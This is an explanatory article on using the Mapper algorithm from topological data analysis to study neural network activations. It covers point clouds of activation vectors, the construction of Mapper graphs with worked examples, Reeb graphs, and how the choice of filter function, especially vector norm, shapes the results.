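# Mapper graphs of neural network activations

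## Activation vectors as a cloud of points

A Mapper graph summarizes the shape of a large data set. Each node stands for a cluster of similar data points, and an edge joins two nodes whose clusters have points in common. The algorithm that produces the graph, Mapper, comes from topological data analysis. This field uses topology (the mathematics of connectedness and holes) to describe data with too many dimensions to plot. Since 2019, a few research groups have run Mapper on the internal activity of neural networks, mostly image classifiers and small language models. They hope to learn which inputs a trained network places close together, where groups of inputs divide, and whether the arrangement forms a ring anywhere.

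Trained networks are hard to interpret because researchers can read every number inside them but have no labels for what the numbers mean. Studying single neurons is of limited help, because the same neuron can respond to very different kinds of image. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) therefore studied the shape formed by the responses of all the neurons in a layer, taken together, to hundreds of thousands of images.

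### Where Mapper came from

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson presented Mapper at a computer graphics symposium in 2007, before it was used on neural networks. In their paper, *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, they aimed for a simple picture that a person could understand and that would show where to look more closely, rather than a fully accurate representation of the data. In one illustration, Mapper recovers a ring of clusters from a noisy circle of points. They also applied the method to data on diabetes patients and to the comparison of 3D shapes.

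Medical researchers then took up Mapper. Nicolau and colleagues ran it on gene-activity measurements from breast tumours, arranged by how far each tumour departed from healthy tissue. They found a previously unreported subtype of oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, and *Genomics data analysis via spectral shape and topology* reports that these patients had an excellent prognosis. The review *Topological data analysis in biomedicine* treats this study as the prototype. Sorting patients into subgroups has since accounted for most uses of Mapper in healthcare, according to another review, *The topology of data*. The graph can also show how clusters connect. In *Identification of relevant genetic alterations in cancer using topological data analysis*, a study of low-grade gliomas (a kind of brain tumour), the Mapper graph had three regions consistent with the known subtypes. Thin bridges between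 the regions suggested that some tumours have a profile typical of more than one subtype. Much the same reasoning applies to neural networks, with inputs in place of patients.

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) divides the Mapper work on networks into studies of weights (the parameters learned in training) and studies of activations. *TopoAct*, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2021, was the first of the activation studies. Rathore and colleagues believed it was the first tool for exploring branches and loops among activation vectors, and they credit a Twitter message by Chris Olah, a researcher on neural network interpretability, with inspiring the project. The main follow-up on image classifiers is *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues,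 2022). Archit Rathore and Bei Wang worked on both papers, so the two studies are not independent.

### From one input to a list of numbers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. In the simplest kind, a fully connected layer, the computation is

a = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for φ is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. The whole list is the activation vector: what one layer produces for one input. Training sets W and b. Once they are fixed, any change in the vector comes from a change in the input.

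The image classifiers in this literature use convolutional layers, which produce many vectors from a single image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image or the previous layer's output. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the kernel's pattern. The sums from one kernel form a grid of numbers called a channel. A layer with c kernels produces c channels, so its output for one image is a block of c × n × m numbers, where n is the grid's height and m is its width.

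The usual methods for comparing two layers flatten this block into a single vector of c·n·m numbers per image, as Purvine and colleagues note. The Mapper studies instead make one vector for each position in the grid, using the number at that position in every channel. A toy layer with three channels and a 2 × 2 grid has 12 numbers in its block, which give four vectors of three numbers each. In InceptionV1, the classifier that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2014, layer 4c has a 14 × 14 grid, so one image gives 196 vectors. The vectors have 256 numbers in layer 3a, 480 in 3b and 512 in 4a.

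An activation vector from a convolutional layer describes a patch of an image and its surroundings. A position's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it, grows with depth. Purvine and colleagues give each vector the label of the image it came from, so a patch of blue sky can be labeled "airplane" in one photograph and "bird" in another. If a cluster holds both labels, the patches may simply look alike, and the network has not necessarily confused the two classes.

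Transformers, the networks behind current language models, start from text split into tokens, usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one that mixes in information from other tokens. The word "spring" therefore starts from the same vocabulary entry in "the spring snapped" and "a wet spring" but ends up with different vectors. The example in this literature is BERT, a language model from 2018. Its base version has 12 layers, and each gives every token a vector of 768 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens has 120 activation vectors.

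### From many inputs to a point cloud

Just as a list of two numbers fixes a point in the plane, a list of 768 numbers fixes a point in a 768-dimensional space. We can't picture that space, but we can compute distances in it as easily as in the plane. The vectors that one layer produces for many inputs form a point cloud, which is a finite set of points with a rule for the distance between any two of them. Purvine and colleagues write the cloud as a table with N·p rows and c columns, for N images, p vectors from each image, and c channels. Each layer has its own cloud, so the BERT data in *TopoAct* form 12 clouds from the same text, each with 81,857 points in 768 dimensions.

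The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero, while their Euclidean distance is √5. Similarly, if a layer responds to two patches with the same pattern but twice the strength, the two activation vectors are separated in Euclidean distance but have a cosine distance of zero. Rathore and colleagues used Euclidean distance for several of their BERT graphs and cosine distance for at least one.

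Which vectors go into the cloud is a choice as well, and for convolutional layers a large one. Had *TopoAct* kept every position of layer 4c for its 300,000 images, the cloud would have held 58.8 million points. The studies use these sampling rules:

| Sampling | Vectors kept | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 per image | Pick one grid position by chance |
| Full | n·m per image | Keep every grid position |
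| Top-norm | 1 per image | Keep the vector with the greatest length |
| Foreground | 1 or 5 per image | Keep the positions with the most foreground pixels in their receptive fields |
| Background | 1 or 5 per image | Keep the positions with the most background pixels in their receptive fields |
| All tokens | 1 per token | Keep every token of a text collection |

*TopoAct* used random sampling on InceptionV1, with 300 images from each of 1,000 classes, and left out positions at the border of the grid because the image edge distorts them. Purvine and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has very small images in ten classes. They built Mapper graphs from random, full, foreground and background samples, and used top-norm sampling only in separate experiments without Mapper. To tell foreground from background, they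 ran an automatic segmentation program on each image, then weighted every grid position by the number of foreground (or background) pixels in its receptive field. The program worked poorly on the busy backgrounds of the larger ImageNet photographs, so they segmented those with a neural network instead.

Each sampling rule can bias the cloud. A random position often lands on grass or sky. Full sampling uses every position, but neighbouring positions in one image have overlapping receptive fields, so the points are far from independent, and a string of nearby points may come from a single photograph. Foreground sampling depends on how well the segmentation worked. Text has a similar problem, since about 11,000 of the 81,857 tokens in the BERT data (13%) are punctuation marks. Rathore and colleagues write that their examples are specific to the images and vectors they chose, and that they cannot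 verify that 300,000 vectors are enough to reconstruct the space the vectors come from.

### Pieces, branches and loops

A finite set of points has an interesting shape only if one treats the points as a sample from a continuous object, or picks a distance below which two points count as neighbours. Otherwise every point is isolated. If the chosen distance is very small, each point is its own piece, and if it is very large, the whole cloud is a single piece, so the interesting cases occur at distances in between.

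At a given threshold, a connected piece (or component) is a set of points in which short hops lead from any point to any other, and no short hop leads out of the set. A branch is a strand that runs separately from a place where the cloud divides. A loop is a strand that returns to its start around an empty middle. For example, a lowercase "i" has two pieces, a "Y" is one piece that divides into branches, and an "O" is one piece with a loop. Purvine and colleagues test on two nested circles, which have two pieces, two loops and no branches.

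Homology, the standard topological way of counting pieces and holes, does not detect branches, because a "Y" and a straight line each have one piece and no holes. Ballester and colleagues similarly note that the usual topological techniques can detect an extra piece in the region a classifier assigns to a class, but not a bulge. Mapper can show branches because it slices the cloud along a chosen function before clustering the points. Singh and colleagues write that, with one such function, the output gives information about components, loops and "flares", their word for arms that stick out.

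What would any of this mean for a network? The readings below are hypotheses, and each has a duller rival.

Two separate pieces in the cloud suggest that the layer keeps two groups of inputs apart, such as ships and frogs. The data set could also cause the gap, since without images of intermediate cases the cloud will have no points for them, whatever the network does.

A branch suggests that inputs on the common stem share a feature and that a second feature separates them further along each arm. Rathore and colleagues interpret one branch in InceptionV1 this way, with animal legs along one arm, human faces along the other, and pictures containing both where the arms meet. But a stem can also hold inputs to which the layer responds only weakly, and those may lie close together because their vectors contain little to distinguish them.

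A loop has two natural interpretations. It may reflect a property that varies cyclically, such as the orientation of an edge. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so the vectors for a slowly turning line could well trace a ring. A loop may also reflect two routes between the same ends, where one kind of input shades into another through two different sorts of intermediate case. Both kinds of loop have the same shape, so telling them apart requires looking at the inputs along the loop. One loop in *TopoAct* runs through patches of dogs and foxes that seem to show fur, noses, ears and eyes. Body parts have no obvious circular order, so the second interpretation seems to fit better there, if the loop is real.

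The shape may also come from the data. Carlsson and colleagues reported in 2008 that small patches of natural photographs form a circle of this kind before any network has processed them, and a layer could preserve that circle without having learned anything about it. Even if training did produce a loop, later layers might not use it.

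## How Mapper turns a point cloud into a graph

Mapper clusters a point cloud one slice at a time and lets the slices overlap, so that some points belong to two clusters. These shared points show how one group leads into the next, which an ordinary clustering algorithm doesn't record because it divides the whole cloud at once. Singh and colleagues describe this method as partial clustering.

### The five steps

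Let X be the point cloud, for instance all the activation vectors collected from one layer.

1. Choose a filter function f: X → ℝ, a rule that gives each point one number.
2. Cover f(X), the set of all filter values, with overlapping intervals V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ.
3. For each interval Vⱼ, take the slice f⁻¹(Vⱼ), meaning every point whose filter value falls in Vⱼ. Cluster the points of the slice by their distances in the original space.
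4. Make each cluster a node.
5. Draw an edge between two nodes if their clusters share at least one point.

The toy examples below use height as the filter, while the activation studies mostly use the length of the vector. The intervals usually have equal length. If the filter values span a range of width R, and each interval shares a fraction p of its length with the next, then the length of each interval is

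l = R / (n − (n − 1)p)

because every interval after the first adds only (1 − p)l of new ground.

Singh and colleagues allow any clustering algorithm in step 3. They treat clustering as the statistical version of splitting a continuous shape into its connected pieces. The activation studies use DBSCAN, which takes a radius ε and a minimum point count, minPts. DBSCAN finds points with at least minPts points within distance ε, joins those that lie within ε of each other into clusters, and adds their remaining neighbours to those clusters. It discards everything else as noise, so a Mapper graph can leave out part of the data.

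Steps 4 and 5 build what topologists call the nerve of a collection of sets, which has a node for each set and an edge wherever two sets share a point. In Mapper the sets are the clusters, not the slices. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) notes that two overlapping intervals make an edge possible but do not guarantee one, since a cluster in one slice may share no points with a given cluster in the next.

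### Twelve points on a circle

In a simple example, 12 points lie on a circle of radius 1, at angles 15°, 45°, 75° and so on up to 345°. The filter f is height, which runs from −1 at the bottom of the circle to 1 at the top. Three equal intervals with 30% overlap cover this range, and the formula gives each a length of 2 / (3 − 0.6) ≈ 0.83. The clustering joins any two points closer than 0.6. Neighbouring points on the circle are 0.52 apart and points two steps apart are 1.0 apart, so only neighbours join.

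| Interval | Filter values | Points in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | −1 to −0.17 | 195°, 225°, 255°, 285°, 315°, 345° | One: the lower arc |
| V₂ | −0.42 to 0.42 | 15°, 165°, 195°, 345° | Two: left (165°, 195°) and right (15°, 345°) |
| V₃ | 0.17 to 1 | 15°, 45°, 75°, 105°, 135°, 165° | One: the upper arc |

The four clusters become four nodes. The lower arc shares the point at 195° with the left cluster and the point at 345° with the right cluster. The upper arc shares the point at 165° with the left cluster and the point at 15° with the right cluster. These shared points give four edges, which connect the nodes in a ring.

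To count loops without looking at a picture, compute

loops = edges − nodes + connected components

A connected graph with no loops has one edge fewer than it has nodes, and each further edge closes one loop. Here the number of loops is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. In Purvine and colleagues' example of two nested circles, five intervals produce 12 clusters. These form two separate rings with 12 edges in total, so the number of loops is 12 − 12 + 2 = 2.

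An edge only records that two clusters overlap. The Jaccard index also records how much. For clusters A and B it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of shared points divided by the number of points in either cluster. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical clusters. The lower arc has six points, the left cluster has two, and they share one, so their edge has weight 1/7, or about 0.14. By symmetry the other three edges have the same weight.

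If the three intervals in this example meet without overlapping, every point belongs to only one slice, so no two clusters share a point and the graph has four isolated nodes. An overlap of 10% gives the same result, because none of the 12 points lies in the two narrow bands of height where the intervals overlap. The points at 195° and 225° are still close enough to join, but they are in different slices, and Mapper compares points only within a slice.

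If the analyst instead keeps the 30% overlap but skips the clustering and makes each slice a node, the graph is a chain of three nodes with no loop, because the left and right sides of the circle merge in the middle slice. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis* makes this point with a similar three-interval circle.

Clustering by height alone would destroy the loop in the same way. The points at 195° and 345° are on opposite sides of the circle, 1.93 apart, but they have the same height, so an algorithm given only heights would treat them as the same point. Mapper therefore clusters in the original space and uses the filter only to decide which points go into a slice together. This matters even more for activation vectors, since two vectors can have the same length and point in unrelated directions. Rathore and colleagues make a related argument for *TopoAct* over the activation atlas, an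 earlier visualization tool that first places the vectors on a flat map and then averages those that land close together. If the map distorts which vectors are neighbours, the averages will reflect that distortion.

Clustering in the original space, before projecting, avoids one source of distortion but does not ensure good clusters. Distances between points tend to become similar in very high dimensions, as Rathore and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes it harder to find a radius that separates one cluster from another.

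### Edges, triangles and the full nerve

If the overlap p is below 50%, no point can lie in more than two intervals, and edges run only between clusters in neighbouring slices. Two clusters in the same slice never share a point, provided that the clustering algorithm puts each point in at most one cluster. Every edge therefore connects a cluster in an odd-numbered slice to one in an even-numbered slice. This makes the graph bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups with no edges inside either group. *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data* (2026) gives the corresponding result for continuous shapes.

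So every loop in such a graph has an even number of nodes, and the shortest possible loop has four, like the circle above. The loop of dog and fox patches in *TopoAct*, where Rathore and colleagues used 30% overlap, has six.

Larger overlaps can create loops where the data have none. If three intervals that overlap by 60% cover a long, straight row of points, the points near the middle lie in all three intervals, so an edge connects every pair of the three nodes. The formula then gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 loop.

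The full nerve avoids this mistake because, besides nodes and edges, it includes a filled triangle wherever three sets share a point and a solid tetrahedron wherever four do. The triangle from the straight line is filled, so it encloses nothing. A Mapper graph keeps only the nodes and edges, so anyone counting loops at high overlap has to check whether the clusters in a triangle all share a point.

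### The Reeb graph

Mapper's continuous counterpart is the Reeb graph, which Georges Reeb introduced in 1946. It is defined for a function f on a continuous shape. For each value c, the level set f⁻¹(c) contains every point where f equals c. To get the Reeb graph of f, we shrink each connected piece of each level set to a single point and keep these points in the order in which the pieces follow one another as c changes.

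For a circle with height as f, the level set has one point at the bottom, two at every height in between, and one at the top, so the Reeb graph is also a circle. A sphere has one connected ring at each height, which shrinks to a point at the top and bottom. Its Reeb graph is a line segment, which does not show that the sphere is hollow. A doughnut surface standing on its edge has one ring near the bottom, two where the hole separates its sides, and one again near the top, so its Reeb graph is a line with one loop in the middle. The surface has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, but the second is missing from the graph because it lies within a single level set.

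Mapper replaces each part of this construction with something a computer can obtain from a finite sample. It uses slices of some thickness instead of level sets, clusters instead of connected pieces, and shared points to record which piece continues into which. Singh and colleagues call the result a stochastic version of the Reeb graph. They write that a fine enough cover recovers the Reeb graph exactly, and that a coarse one gives a simplified image of it. *Topology Understanding of B-Spline Surface/Surface Intersection with Mapper* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by Munch and Wang that Mapper and the Reeb graph agree in the limit.

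We can infer little about a fixed set of points from a limit of this kind, though. With the 12 points on the circle, using ten intervals instead of three makes the graph worse. Four of the ten slices are empty and no point lies in two slices, so Mapper returns ten isolated nodes. Finer slices need more data to fill the overlaps. The conditions under which the theorems apply to samples belong with the tests of whether a branch or loop is real.

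Using two filters can recover some of the structure lost with one. Each slice then contains the points whose two filter values fall in the same rectangle, formed by one interval from each filter. Singh and colleagues sampled 1,500 points from a doughnut surface, placed them at a random orientation in 30-dimensional space, and used two filters with eight intervals each and 50% overlap. The full nerve had 325 nodes and the correct counts: one piece, two independent loops and one enclosed hollow. *TopoAct* and Purvine and colleagues use a single filter, so the limits of the Reeb graph apply to their results.

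### Reading a branch or a loop

A Mapper graph made with one filter can be read like a Reeb graph, by moving from low to high filter values and tracking how the clusters in one slice connect to those in the next.

A point cloud shaped like a "Y" can be cut into five slices, with height as the filter. The lowest two slices cross the stem, the third contains the fork, and the top two cross the arms. Mapper finds one cluster in each of the first three slices and two in each of the last two. The cluster at the fork has one edge down to the stem and one up to each arm. This makes it a branching node, where a chain of clusters splits into two or more chains. The graph has seven nodes, six edges and one component, so the loop count is zero.

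A branch forms when a slice splits as the filter value rises and the arms never meet again. If the same "Y" is turned upside down, it starts as two separate chains that merge, so the direction of the split depends on both the filter and the cloud.

A loop forms when a branch of the graph splits and later rejoins. In the circle, the single cluster at the bottom is followed by two in the middle and one at the top. The noisy circle that Singh and colleagues used gives the same sequence when the filter is distance from its leftmost point. At overlaps below 50%, edges connect only nodes in neighbouring slices. A loop therefore splits at its lowest node, which connects to two nodes in the slice above, and rejoins at its highest node, which connects to two in the slice below. A ring that bends up and down can split and rejoin several times.

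The 3D models that Singh and colleagues used show the branch rule on a more complicated shape. Their filter was the average distance from each point to all the others, which is low in the middle of a body and high at its extremities. In the graph of a horse, the nodes with low values form the torso. The front legs and the neck branch off at one end, and the hind legs and the tail at the other.

In an example from *Mapper Interactive* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), each point is one US state on one day of the COVID-19 epidemic in 2020, described by seven figures such as cases, deaths and tests. The filter is the number of days since 12 April, so each slice holds all the states over a short period, and states with similar figures fall into the same cluster. In a graph of nine states, Florida and Texas share nodes until about day 92, and Arizona and Georgia until about day 100. New Jersey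 leaves the main chain much earlier, and New York forms a separate component.

These branching points match the days on which the states' curves of confirmed cases separate. The comparison is by eye and uses only one of the seven figures, but it tests the rule for reading the graph against something outside the graph. Activation vectors usually have no such curve to check against. Their filter is also harder to interpret than a date. If the graph is sliced by vector length, a branch means that longer vectors separate into groups, and the analyst still has to find out what the vectors in each group have in common.

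*Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) describes Mapper as a summary of data relative to a chosen measurement, rather than a fixed property of the data. For example, slicing the "Y" from left to right can put its whole stem in the middle slice together with the fork. That slice then forms one cluster connected to an arm on each side, so the graph is a chain with no branching node.

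### Reading the drawing

In *TopoAct*, a node's size shows how many activation vectors its cluster contains, its colour shows their average filter value, and the thickness of an edge shows the Jaccard index. Mapper Interactive can also draw a pie chart on each node to show how its points divide among labels, such as the classes of an image data set. These conventions are common but not universal.

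In a drawing of a Mapper graph, only the edges show which clusters share data points, and the positions of the nodes have no meaning. Programs usually place the nodes with a force-directed layout, which pulls connected nodes together and pushes the others apart until the positions settle. Running the layout again may rotate the graph, mirror it or bend a straight chain into a curve. Two components drawn side by side may be far apart in the original space.

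The number of nodes along a path does not measure distance, because a cover with twice as many intervals will cut the same stretch of data into roughly twice as many nodes. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues treat paths through graphs of language-model activations as possible traces of a gradual change in meaning. The order of nodes along a path can support that interpretation, but the length of the path cannot.

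Colouring nodes by filter value can distinguish graphs that otherwise look the same. Singh and colleagues consider points on a line and points in a plane, with a bell-shaped density as the filter. Both produce a plain chain of nodes. On the line, the low-density points form two separate groups, one on each side of the peak, so the colours show low density at both ends of the chain and high density in the middle. In the plane, the low-density points form a single connected ring, so the colours show low density at one end of the chain and high density at the other.

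Node sizes do not add up to the size of the data set. Points in the overlaps count twice, so the four nodes of the circle have sizes 6, 2, 2 and 6, which sum to 16 even though the circle has 12 points. Noise points do not count toward any node.

Edge thickness can also be misleading. If a cluster of five points lies entirely inside a neighbouring cluster of 1,000, the Jaccard index is only 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the edge will look faint even though every point of the small cluster is shared. *TopoAct* lets users hide edges below a chosen Jaccard value, which can change the shape of the graph. In the 12-point example, a threshold of 0.15 would remove all four edges and therefore the loop.

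### Software and running time

Several free programs carry out these steps. KeplerMapper, a Python library, lets users supply their own filter and clustering algorithm. Mapper Interactive builds on KeplerMapper and adds a browser interface where users can change the settings, select a path or component, and analyse the points in it. The Python libraries giotto-tda and tda-mapper also apply a filter, a cover and clustering in that order. Rathore and colleagues made the graphs in *TopoAct* with a modified version of KeplerMapper, and Purvine and colleagues used an extended version of Mapper Interactive.

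Most of the computing time goes into calculating the distances that DBSCAN needs. A slice with m points has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the time grows roughly with the square of m. Cutting the cloud into slices greatly reduces the number of pairs. A cloud of 300,000 vectors has about 45 billion pairs. Divided evenly among 70 slices with 30% overlap, it has about 6,100 vectors in each slice and 1.3 billion pairs in total. The reduction is smaller for real activation vectors, because many of their lengths are close to a middle value and a few slices therefore contain far more points than the rest.

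Mapper Interactive runs faster by computing all the distances within a slice in advance, so that DBSCAN can look them up. Rathore and colleagues found that this made it about six times faster than standard KeplerMapper on 300,000 ImageNet activation vectors. A graphics processor roughly halved the time again for the larger clouds. Storing the distances takes more memory, and peak use was up to 1.7 times that of KeplerMapper in their tests. The method stops helping when slices become very large, because the table of distances for a slice of 100,000 points has ten billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

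| Data | Points | Dimensions | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, layer 3a (*TopoAct*) | 300,000 | 256 | Server, 128–256 cores, 504–1,024 GB memory | About 15 minutes |
| InceptionV1, layer 5b (*TopoAct*) | 300,000 | 1,024 | Server, 128–256 cores, 504–1,024 GB memory | 25–30 minutes |
| ResNet-18 activations (Mapper Interactive) | 1 million | 256 | 8 cores in use, 32 GB memory | About 3 minutes |
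| Random vectors (Mapper Interactive) | 10 million | 128 | 8 cores in use, 32 GB memory | 29 minutes |
| Mapper Interactive in a browser | 100,000 | 512 | Core i5 computer, 8 GB memory | About 3 minutes |
| Mapper Interactive in a browser | 200,000 | 512 | Core i5 computer, 8 GB memory | About 1 hour |

The two projects cannot be compared directly because their data and machines differ. In the last two rows, doubling the number of points on a small computer made the job take about 20 times longer.

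A single graph is therefore practical to compute for a layer of this size, but other parts of an analysis can take longer. In *TopoAct*, making synthetic pictures for all 300,000 activation vectors, to suggest what kind of image patch would produce each one, took about eight hours on average. Repeating Mapper with different settings also takes time. The public version of *TopoAct* offers three overlaps and two ways of choosing ε for each of nine layers, or 54 graphs in total. At 15 to 30 minutes each, they take 13.5 to 27 hours on a large server.

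## Choosing the filter function

Rathore and colleagues used the same filter, the length of the activation vector, for all 54 public graphs of InceptionV1, which differ in layer, overlap and DBSCAN radius. Another filter would divide the same vectors differently and might show other branches and loops. Singh and colleagues warned in 2007 that Mapper's output depends heavily on the choice of filter. Rathore and colleagues say that finding a better way to choose one than best practice or a rule of thumb is still an open problem.

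### What the filter decides

Mapper can separate parts of a structure only where the filter varies along it. A simple loop, with the filter rising on one side and falling on the other, appears in the graph only if some slice cuts it into two pieces. That slice must miss both the lowest and the highest filter value on the loop, so the loop's filter values must span more than the length l of one interval. If the loop is densely sampled and the clustering can tell its two sides apart, a span above (2 − p)l is always enough, where p is the overlap between intervals, because a new interval starts every (1 − p)l. With 70 intervals and 30% overlap, a loop must span more than about 2% of the full range of filter values to appear, and under the same sampling and clustering conditions it always appears above about 3.4%.

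*Skeletal Prototypes on Iterative Nerve Expansions* (2026) describes a similar limit in terms of the Reeb graph. For a well-behaved filter, the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph differ only in features that depend on where the intervals fall relative to the filter's critical values, the values where pieces appear, split, merge or end.

If the filter is constant on a loop, the whole loop always falls into the same slice, so no choice of intervals can reveal it. Python Mapper's *Filter functions*, the documentation of a free Mapper program, includes a filter that gives every point the value zero. With this filter, Mapper clusters the whole point cloud once and returns a graph without edges. By contrast, Singh and colleagues note that if the data form a tree and the filter is distance from the root, Mapper recovers the tree, given suitable settings.

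### The main filters

Singh and colleagues distinguish two uses of a filter. A filter computed from the data, such as density, helps describe the point cloud, while one supplied by the analyst, such as a patient's age, shows how that quantity relates to the cloud's shape. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that the application often guides the choice of filter.

In the formulas below, N is the number of points, D is the number of entries in a vector, and d(x, y) is the distance between points x and y.

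| Filter | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_D²) | The vector is long |
| Eccentricity | ((1/N) Σ d(x, y)^q)^(1/q), summed over all points y | The point is far from most others |
| Density | C Σ exp(−d(x, y)²/h), summed over all points y | The point has many close neighbours |
| First principal component | u₁·x, where u₁ is the direction of greatest variance | The point lies far along that direction |
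| Class probability | exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the network's score for class k | The network favours class c |

Eccentricity separates the middle of a point cloud from its outer points without requiring a centre. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* uses q = 1 and measures distance as the sum of absolute differences, so patients unlike the rest have high values. As q grows, the largest distances count for more, and in the limit the filter is the distance to the farthest point.

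A density filter suits point clouds with a crowded core and sparse arms. In the density estimate, the constant C only sets the scale, while h sets the size of the neighbourhood. Singh and colleagues applied this filter to six measurements from each of 145 people in a diabetes study. Earlier researchers had seen a core with two arms in a three-dimensional projection of these data. The Mapper graph also had two low-density arms, which corresponded to the two main types of diabetes.

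Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a point cloud varies most, and its coordinates are the most common filter among the applications in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025). A filter that uses only the coordinate along the first principal direction, u₁, is constant on any loop perpendicular to u₁, so the loop does not appear in the Mapper graph.

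A class probability orders inputs by how strongly the network favours one answer. When a network is confident, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the middle intervals are nearly empty. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) shows three tweets on which five annotators split three to two over whether the tweet was offensive. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, still gave its answer a probability above 96% for all three. The difference between two class scores, z_a − z_b, spreads such inputs out more. In a convolutional network, the probability belongs to the whole image, so all the activation vectors from one image get the same filter value.

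### Vector length as strength of response

The main activation studies use the L2 norm as the filter. It takes little computation because each vector's length depends on that vector alone, whereas eccentricity and density require the distances between all pairs of vectors. Yan and colleagues also justified the choice by saying that the norm captures how strongly a token activates the language model and that it gave meaningful results in earlier work on hidden layers. Rathore and colleagues used it throughout and reported no comparison with other filters.

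The reason for using the Euclidean norm as the filter makes sense for layers that end in max(0, z), where the zero vector means that no neuron responds. Even there, the norm combines how many neurons respond with how strongly they respond. One neuron with activation 10 and a hundred neurons with activation 1 both give a norm of 10.

Another worry, which Rathore and colleagues discuss in their supplement, is that high-dimensional vectors may all have nearly the same length. If the D entries of a vector are independent draws from the same normal distribution centered at zero, the norms vary by only about 1/√(2D) of their average, or 4.4% for 256 entries and 2.2% for 1,024. In the supplement's plots for nine layers of InceptionV1, the norms form bell-shaped distributions with long tails. Rathore and colleagues call the variance reasonably large but give no figures for it.

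Mapper can still run when the filter has a narrow spread, because the cover divides whatever range the filter has. Long tails cause more trouble, because the longest and shortest vectors set the range and equal intervals then put most of the vectors into a few middle slices. Rathore and colleagues report some nodes with only a few vectors and others with thousands. They find the largest nodes hard to interpret because the three most common classes may not represent the whole cluster. The branches and loops they present come from relatively small clusters, and the branching nodes in their three InceptionV1 branches hold 136, 381 and 398 of the 300,000 vectors. Rathore and colleagues suggest using shorter intervals where the norms are dense, which is similar to the idea in *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024).

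### When every vector has the same length

With the norm as the filter, Mapper misses the loop in the 12-point circle used earlier. The circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, so every point has norm 1 and falls into the same slice. Clustering then joins neighbours all the way round into a single node, and the loop count is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Eccentricity and density also miss the loop because, by symmetry, every point has the same set of distances to the others. Height reveals the loop because it changes around the circle.

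Moving the circle away from the origin makes the loop reappear in the Mapper graph, although the distances between points stay the same. With the centre 3 units from the origin, the norms run from about 2 to 4, and three intervals with 40% overlap give a ring of four nodes. A constant offset in a layer's output shifts the activations in the same way, and a fully connected layer that follows can cancel the offset with its biases. The norm filter can therefore show or hide a loop because of a shift that doesn't affect what the next layer can compute.

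Subtracting the average vector from every point before computing the filter removes this dependence. Eccentricity with Euclidean distance and q = 2 also removes it, because its square equals the squared distance from the average vector plus a constant. Neither approach can distinguish points on a circle centred on their average, because they are all the same distance from it.

Many language models normalise their vectors, which puts them close to the constant-norm case. Layer normalisation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean m of its entries and divides by their standard deviation s. It then rescales and shifts each entry with learned constants:

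zᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s,  yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ

The squares of the zᵢ add up to D, ignoring a tiny constant that programs add to avoid division by zero, so every z has length √D (about 27.7 for BERT, where D = 768). Doubling x leaves z unchanged. If all γᵢ were equal and all βᵢ were zero, every output would have the same norm, and Mapper with the norm as its filter would reduce to ordinary clustering.

BERT ends each layer with layer normalisation. The norms of its outputs still vary because the trained γᵢ and βᵢ are not uniform, but they no longer reflect the length of x. They depend on which entries of z are large, since entries with a large γᵢ count for more. This weakens the argument that the norm measures how strongly a token activates the model, at least for BERT's layer outputs. The argument is stronger for models that normalise only the input to each block and don't fix the length of the running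 vector.

Rathore and colleagues plotted activation norms only for InceptionV1, so how widely they vary in BERT remains an open question in this literature. In their study of RoBERTa-Large, which like BERT normalises its layer outputs, Rair and colleagues rescaled every filter to run from 0 to 1. This makes filters easy to compare, but it stretches even a narrow spread of norms across the full range, so the graph alone can't show whether the vectors differed in length by 2% or by a factor of two. Anyone using the norm as a filter should report its minimum, maximum and standard deviation.

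### Why classes along rays give a star

Suppose that the vectors of each of K classes lie along a separate ray from the origin, at varying distances. The norm then measures position along each ray. At distance t from the origin, two rays at an angle θ are 2t·sin(θ/2) apart. This gap grows with t, and a slice that starts at distance t joins the two rays if the gap there is at most ε and separates them otherwise.

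Suppose ten perpendicular rays of length 10 are densely sampled, with ε = 1 and five intervals at 30% overlap. The first slice contains the origin and forms one cluster. The second starts at 1.84, where the rays are 2.6 apart, so it splits into ten clusters, as do the remaining slices. The graph is a star with one hub and ten arms of four nodes each, so it has 41 nodes, 40 edges and no loops. If several slices start close enough to the origin to join the rays, the hub becomes a short chain.

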